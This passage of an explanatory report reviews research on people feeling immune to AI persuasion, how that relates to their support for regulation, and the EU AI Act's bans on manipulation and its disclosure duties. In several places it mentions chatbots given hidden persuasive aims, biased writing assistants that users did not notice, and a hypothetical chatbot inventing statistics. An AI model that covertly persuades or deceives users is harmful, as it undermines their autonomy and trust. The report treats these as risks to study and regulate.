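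Deepfakes are a useful comparison because few people would miss them. Only about 3% of the Swiss participants had ever made one. People who felt more able to recognise deepfakes wanted slightly more regulation (0.05 points for each extra point of confidence, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.10), although Vogler and colleagues had predicted they would want less. This suggests that support is low among confident ChatGPT users partly because they like the product.

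People who think others are much more vulnerable than they are may not do much to educate them. Li and Yan (2024), in *Does a perceptual gap lead to actions against digital misinformation?*, surveyed 1,500 Chinese medical students, who know more about health than most of the public. Students who saw a larger gap between others' vulnerability and their own were less inclined to rebut health misinformation or share corrections. Yet students who felt more capable of identifying misinformation were more inclined to do both, even though they also tended to see a larger gap.

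### What happens when confidence falls

All the surveys so far compare different people, who may differ in many ways besides how immune they feel. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) followed the same people before and after an experience that weakened their confidence. Participants looked at 20 Twitter profiles, half of them social bots (accounts that software at least partly controls), and tried to say which were which. Nobody told them whether they were right.

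Across two experiments with 964 people, the task had these effects:

| Average rating | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in recognising bots (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| Influence of bots on oneself (1 to 5) | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Influence of bots on others (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The task made people feel less immune, since they now rated bots' influence on themselves higher. But their rating for others rose even more, so they felt slightly more immune relative to other people.

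Yan and colleagues asked about regulation in their second experiment, which had 656 participants. The share who wanted rules on bots to become "a lot more strict" rose from 27.1% to 38.6%. People moved further toward strict rules if their confidence fell more (a weight of −0.11 on the change in confidence, or −0.10 in a second version of the analysis) or if their rating of the influence on others rose more (0.10). Changes in their rating of the influence on themselves were not associated with this shift (−0.00).

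The result for confidence fits the argument that feeling immune weakens demand for regulation, but the result for influence on self counts against it. One explanation for both is that participants who struggled to tell bots from people concluded that other users would struggle too. The analysis adjusted for the change in presumed influence on others, but one question on a five-point scale probably doesn't capture everything participants had come to think about other users.

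The experiment had no control group, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. Participants who had just spent time looking for bots could guess what the study was about, and may have given a stricter answer when asked the same question again. Some of the rise might have happened after any task that involved thinking about bots, even one that made people more confident. The comparison among participants is less open to this problem, but the changes in perception, combined with age, education and party, explained only about 3% of the variation in how much people's preferences changed.

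Losing confidence did not lead to much interest in media literacy campaigns. After the task, Yan and colleagues had participants rank seven responses to bots. About 26% ranked laws aimed at platforms first, 23% chose penalties for the people who run bots, and 7% chose media literacy campaigns. Another 14.5% preferred to accept manipulation by bots as normal. Yan and colleagues did not report whether the people who favoured literacy campaigns were the ones who were still confident.

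### Support is already high

Large majorities of Americans favour rules on AI-generated content. Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025) reports that in August 2025, 84% agreed that AI content on social media should carry clear labels and watermarks. The same share wanted protection against the unauthorised use of a person's voice or likeness, with support at 84% among Republicans and 90% among Democrats. 81% thought platforms should have to remove unauthorised deepfakes.

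A poll from earlier that month found less support for labels. In Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* (2025), 71% of 1,509 adults favoured requiring them, 6% opposed it, and the rest were neutral or unsure. The 13-percentage-point difference may come largely from the wording. Boston University asked people whether they agreed with a statement in favour of labels, and some people tend to agree with any survey statement. Verasight asked whether they favoured or opposed the idea and let them say they weren't sure.

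Felt immunity can't be lowering support for labels by much in polls like these. In the Boston University poll, only 4% of people disagreed with requiring labels and another 12% were neutral, so eliminating felt immunity could raise agreement by at most 16 percentage points. It could raise strong agreement by more, since about half of respondents agreed "strongly" and a third simply agreed. It could also make people care more about labels compared with other issues, but neither poll measured this.

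People can support these rules for reasons other than wanting protection from persuasion, so these figures don't show that they want such protection. Someone who thinks no deepfake could fool them can still have their own face or voice copied, so feeling immune gives them no reason to oppose a rule against impersonation. A person can also want a chatbot's messages labelled simply because they dislike not knowing who wrote something.

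Feeling immune to AI persuasion may lead people to favour labels. Someone who believes they can resist AI once they recognise it would think a label is enough protection, although labels do little to make written arguments less persuasive. Felt immunity would then lead people to ask for the wrong safeguard without lowering overall demand for safeguards. Pollsters could test this by asking people to choose between a label and a limit on what a chatbot may do, such as a ban on hidden persuasive aims, and comparing the answers of those who feel more and less immune.

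Lawmakers have acted on some of this demand. By April 2026, 31 American states had laws on deepfakes in political communications, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* (2026), which cites the political website Ballotpedia. In more than half of those states, the law covers material that appears within a set number of days before an election, and most of the laws exempt material that discloses its use of AI. But Vogler and colleagues note that Switzerland rejected a specific regulation on deepfakes in 2025, two years after their survey found average support of 5.10 out of 7.

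### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have lowered felt immunity to persuasive AI in a randomly chosen group of people and then measured their support for rules on it. Without one, we can't tell whether feeling immune changes people's support or is only correlated with other things that do, such as liking ChatGPT.

The most closely related evidence comes from two experiments in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024). People who received information about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely than a control group to support stricter oversight of AI in elections, putting safety before innovation, and stopping AI development. Even without this information, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats in one control group favoured a ban on AI development. The information also changed how people saw their own autonomy, but it had a larger effect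 on their views about regulation.

The experiments show that a short piece of information can increase demand for regulation. They don't show why, because a report about campaigns deceiving voters could make people feel vulnerable, worry about other voters or get angry at the campaigns. Judging by the surveys, worry about others and anger seem more likely explanations than a loss of felt immunity.

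A better test would change people's view of themselves and their view of others separately. Researchers could have all participants talk to a persuasive chatbot, then randomly assign them to four groups. The first group would see accurate results on how far the chatbot had moved people who, like them, had said it couldn't persuade them. The second would see how far it had moved everyone else, the third would see both results, and the fourth would see neither. Researchers would then ask participants how much they thought the chatbot influenced themselves and others, to check that the information had worked as intended, and whether they supported a rule on persuasive chatbots. They would also ask participants to rank that rule against other political issues, to measure how much priority they gave it.

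If felt immunity weakens demand for regulation, people who learned only about people like themselves should want the rule more, or rank it higher, than people who learned neither fact. If they don't, even though they now admit that the chatbot could influence them, the argument is wrong. Results from the group that learned both facts would test the second-person effect without comparing people who already held different beliefs.

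## Correcting overconfidence, and safeguards that do not depend on it

In experiments with advertisements rather than chatbots, psychologists have lowered felt immunity in randomly chosen groups. They found that showing people that a trick has just worked on them protects them more than telling them about it. It is less clear that this would help against a chatbot's arguments, which need not involve any trick. Some safeguards would work even if people continued to overestimate their resistance to persuasion.

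### Showing people that they were fooled

*Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments with students on advertisements that use authority figures. Some of these figures were genuine experts and others were fakes, such as a model dressed as a stockbroker. The researchers trained students to ask whether the authority was real and an expert on the product.

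In the first experiment, the training made advertisements with fake authorities less persuasive and those with genuine experts more persuasive, so the students had learned to tell the two apart rather than just becoming suspicious. By contrast, the warnings about ChatGPT's political bias did not help people judge whether its arguments were sound. In the second experiment, the protection extended to new advertisements, lasted beyond the training session and appeared outside the laboratory.

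The third experiment tested whether showing people their own vulnerability helps. One group looked at an advertisement with a fake stockbroker and wrote down how convincing they found it. The researchers then told them to look back at their answers, and said that if they had found the advertisement even somewhat convincing, they had been fooled. Another group received the lesson and was told that they were vulnerable, but did not have to commit to an answer first. The students who had seen their own mistake resisted the fake authorities most.

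One likely reason is that students who feel immune can learn the rule about authorities and still think only others need it. The demonstration gives them evidence that they are susceptible too. It also avoids the problem in the Princess Diana experiment, where people seem to have inferred their earlier views from their present ones. A student who has just written "fairly convincing" can't easily remember having seen through the advertisement.

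The experiments measured resistance through students' ratings of advertisements, which are weaker evidence than a change in opinion relative to a control group. The lesson was also specific to one tactic. Coutinho and Sagarin (2007) needed a treatment designed for false claims that a product is scarce, which they describe in *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement*.

An argument about rent control has no equivalent of a fake stockbroker for a researcher to point out. Someone whose rating of the policy falls from 70 to 58 may have heard a good reason, so the researcher can't honestly tell them they were fooled. A fairer demonstration would use a chatbot that makes some false claims. Participants would mark which claims they believed, then learn which were false. That could convince people that a chatbot can deceive them, but it wouldn't show them how much its accurate claims had changed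 their views.

People probably also need to see their results. Participants in the social bot experiments never learned their scores, and afterward they felt slightly more immune relative to other people.

### Warning labels and familiarity with AI

Warning labels might also remind people that they are vulnerable. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The (Un)desirable shield*, surveyed 2,373 Americans about labels on AI-generated disinformation that targeted candidates of both parties during the 2024 presidential election. People exposed to the labels reported larger effects on themselves and the general public.

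The study is about the perceived effects of the labels, not of the disinformation itself, so this result may not show a loss of felt immunity. People who say that a label strongly affects them may mean that it stops them from being misled, which is close to the opposite of admitting that disinformation influences them. This reading would also explain why perceived influence was higher among people who saw the labels as socially desirable, particularly for disinformation against Republicans. People like to say that good things influence them, as they do with charity advertisements. Because this was a survey, people who had seen labels may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

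Knowing more about AI may offer some protection. Jillian Fisher, who studies AI and society at the University of Washington, presented research in July 2025 in which people more familiar with how AI models work were less easily persuaded by them, Science News reports. Fisher suggests that knowing a chatbot makes mistakes may help people protect themselves.

If so, some people who feel less susceptible because they understand AI are right, at least compared with others. But familiarity was not randomly assigned. People who know a lot about AI may also be better educated or hold firmer opinions, and either could explain why a chatbot persuaded them less.

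Experiments that teach people about AI, such as the one in which people role-played a language model being trained, provide better evidence that learning about it can protect them. The protection did not seem to come from feeling knowledgeable, so a campaign that only made people feel well informed might not protect them.

### The cost of alarm

A campaign to correct overconfidence could instead make people afraid of AI in general. In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested the effects of similar alarm about disinformation. In May 2022, they randomly assigned 1,790 Americans to read an alarming article about online disinformation, a balanced article, or nothing. Both articles cited the same alarming research, but the balanced one also cited studies showing that disinformation reaches few people and has limited effects.

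People who read nothing already rated disinformation as a serious problem (5.6 out of 7). The table shows how much each article changed people's ratings on seven-point scales, compared with reading nothing.

| Outcome | Alarming article | Balanced article |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation seen as a problem | +0.17 | −0.81 |
| Satisfaction with how democracy works | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Support for restricting online speech | +0.19 | +0.02 |

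The alarming article's two unwanted effects were small and only just distinguishable from zero (95% confidence intervals −0.37 to −0.01 for satisfaction and 0.01 to 0.38 for restrictions). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested only one article, though they expect the effects to add up with repeated exposure. The article had no detectable effect on support for democracy as a system of government or on acceptance of election results. They had worried that people who think their opponents are easily manipulated would stop accepting those results.

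People who think the danger justifies restrictions would welcome more support for them. The questions did mention the drawbacks, asking for example whether the government should restrict false information even if this limits what people can publish. The increase is more troubling if it comes from an exaggerated picture of the danger, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue.

The balanced article reduced how much of a problem people thought disinformation was by nearly five times as much as the alarming article increased it, yet it barely changed support for restrictions. This is surprising, because if seeing disinformation as a bigger problem raised support, the balanced article should have reduced it substantially. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that alarm makes people demand protection more readily than reassurance makes them give it up. Alternatively, the alarming article may have raised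 support in another way, such as by making people angry at technology companies.

An accurate account of AI persuasion might make people worry less without weakening their demand for safeguards. A public body could say that a persuasive conversation shifts most groups' views by several points, that most of this effect fades within a year, and that few everyday chats involve any attempt at persuasion. The experiment was about disinformation, though, and nobody knows whether accurate information about chatbots would have the same effect.

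### Safeguards that need an alert user

Correcting overconfidence matters most for safeguards that rely on the user to do something. The main options differ a great deal in how much they ask:

| Safeguard | What the user must do |
|---|---|
| Label saying that AI wrote a message | Notice it and judge the message differently |
| Warning that a chatbot is biased | Remember it and think of the other side |
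| Right to complain | Realise that manipulation may have happened |
| Model instructed to make only accurate claims | Nothing |
| Testing for manipulation before release | Nothing |
| Ban that authorities investigate themselves | Nothing |

Complaints are a particularly poor way to detect influence that people don't notice. Most users of the biased writing assistants called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, so they would have had nothing to complain about. A regulator that waited for complaints would therefore miss most successful persuasion and hear mainly about clumsy attempts.

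Labels have a different weakness, which is that people can notice and believe them and still be persuaded, as they were in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues. A label identifies who wrote a message but doesn't help readers judge its argument.

Instructing a model to use only accurate arguments requires nothing of the user, and it made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. But accurate arguments can still be one-sided, and someone has to decide what counts as accurate. A campaign that runs its own model can also omit the instruction.

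Testing before release would avoid some of these problems. A developer could randomly assign volunteers to a chatbot with or without a hidden aim, as researchers already do, and measure how much the aim influenced them. This would detect influence that no participant had noticed. It would not settle how much influence is too much, since a chatbot that gives excellent reasons would also influence people a lot.

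### Which safeguards people ask for

How much people think they are influenced themselves has little connection with their overall support for regulation, so felt immunity may affect which safeguards they want more than how many. The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect. People who think they can resist AI once they recognise it might prefer labels, while people who expect to be persuaded anyway might prefer limits on what a chatbot may do.

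The survey by Wei and colleagues supports the first part of this idea better than the second. People who thought the labels had a stronger effect on others were more likely to support restrictive policies and to take preventive action. People who thought the labels had a stronger effect on themselves were more likely to take personal steps that rely on their own alertness, such as improving their AI literacy. They were no more likely to support regulation, which could protect them even when they weren't alert.

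This seems to conflict with Jang and Kim's survey, in which people who saw a wider gap between others and themselves preferred media literacy teaching to regulation. Both results make sense if people who feel affected want to educate themselves, while people who feel immune want *others* to be educated, as may be the case. A public course on resisting AI persuasion could then have many supporters who would never take it themselves.

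Someone could test the hypothesis by showing a random group of participants that a chatbot had deceived them, then asking all participants to divide 100 points between labels, education, testing and bans and, separately, to say how strict the rules should be overall. The hypothesis would be right if the demonstration changed how people divided the points but not how strict they wanted the rules to be. If it changed only the strictness, felt immunity would matter in the way the original argument says.

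### What the EU prohibits

The European Union's AI Act contains both kinds of safeguard. Article 5 bans certain manipulative systems whether or not users notice the manipulation, while Article 50 mostly requires companies to tell people that AI is involved.

The ban in Article 5 applies only when several conditions all hold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Someone must sell, supply or use an AI system that employs subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The result must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

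The Act does not assume that awareness protects people. Recital 29, an explanatory paragraph published alongside the articles, covers techniques that people don't consciously notice and techniques that they notice but can't resist. The company need not have intended significant harm. The harm can build up over time and affect someone other than the person manipulated.

The thresholds are high, however. The recital's examples are serious effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, and it says that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, calls the notion of significant harm ambiguous, and the German regulator's page on *Prohibited practices* says each case needs its own assessment.

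Suppose a landlords' association runs a chatbot that argues against rent control with accurate facts. It could shift people's opinions by 12 points without using a banned technique. If it invented statistics, that might count as deceptive, but an authority would still have to show that the false statistics distorted a decision and were likely to cause significant harm. A changed opinion about rents, or even a changed vote, is hard to fit into that definition. A chatbot that deceives people into putting their savings into a worthless investment fits it much more clearly.

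A breach should be somewhat easier to prove than it looks, because the ban also covers effects on a group, which a randomised experiment can measure. The authority would still need to connect the effect to significant harm.

The prohibitions took effect on 2 February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after they took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under them. That could mean companies comply, harmful cases are rare, or authorities find such cases hard to detect.

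A ban can require companies to have safeguards, as a 2026 amendment shows. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent and on those that produce child sexual abuse material. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A company can break these rules without intending its system to produce such material, if the result is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks adequate safeguards. The amendment's examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse and filtering its output.

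These measures protect people who may never learn that someone made an image of them. A similar duty for persuasion would be harder to write, because a filter can recognise a sexual image, but the same sentence about rents could be honest advice in one conversation and part of a deception in another.

### What the EU requires people to be told

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains its main duties:

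| System or content | What the company or organisation must do |
|---|---|
| Chatbots | Tell people from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious |
| AI-generated text, images, audio and video | Add marks that software can detect |
| Deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial |
| AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Label it, unless a human has reviewed its substance or exercised editorial control |
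| Systems that recognise emotions | Tell people that the system is operating |

Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to add the detectable marks. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt.

The exception for reviewed text covers much of what a campaign might publish. An AI-written article on rent control needs no label if staff carefully check it before it goes online, though checking only the spelling would not be enough. Readers who take a missing label as a sign of human authorship could therefore be wrong even when everyone follows the law.

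The duty to disclose emotion recognition does not require explaining what the system is for. A chatbot that inferred a user's mood from their pulse would have to disclose this, but not that it used the result to choose arguments. The small virtual reality experiment suggests that even that disclosure may do little to protect people's opinions.

The Commission says that telling people they are talking to AI helps them make informed decisions and decide how much to trust it. But a user of the landlords' chatbot would learn from this notice only that the chatbot is AI. Article 50's duty for chatbots, as the Commission describes it, does not include saying who set the chatbot up or which side it was told to argue.
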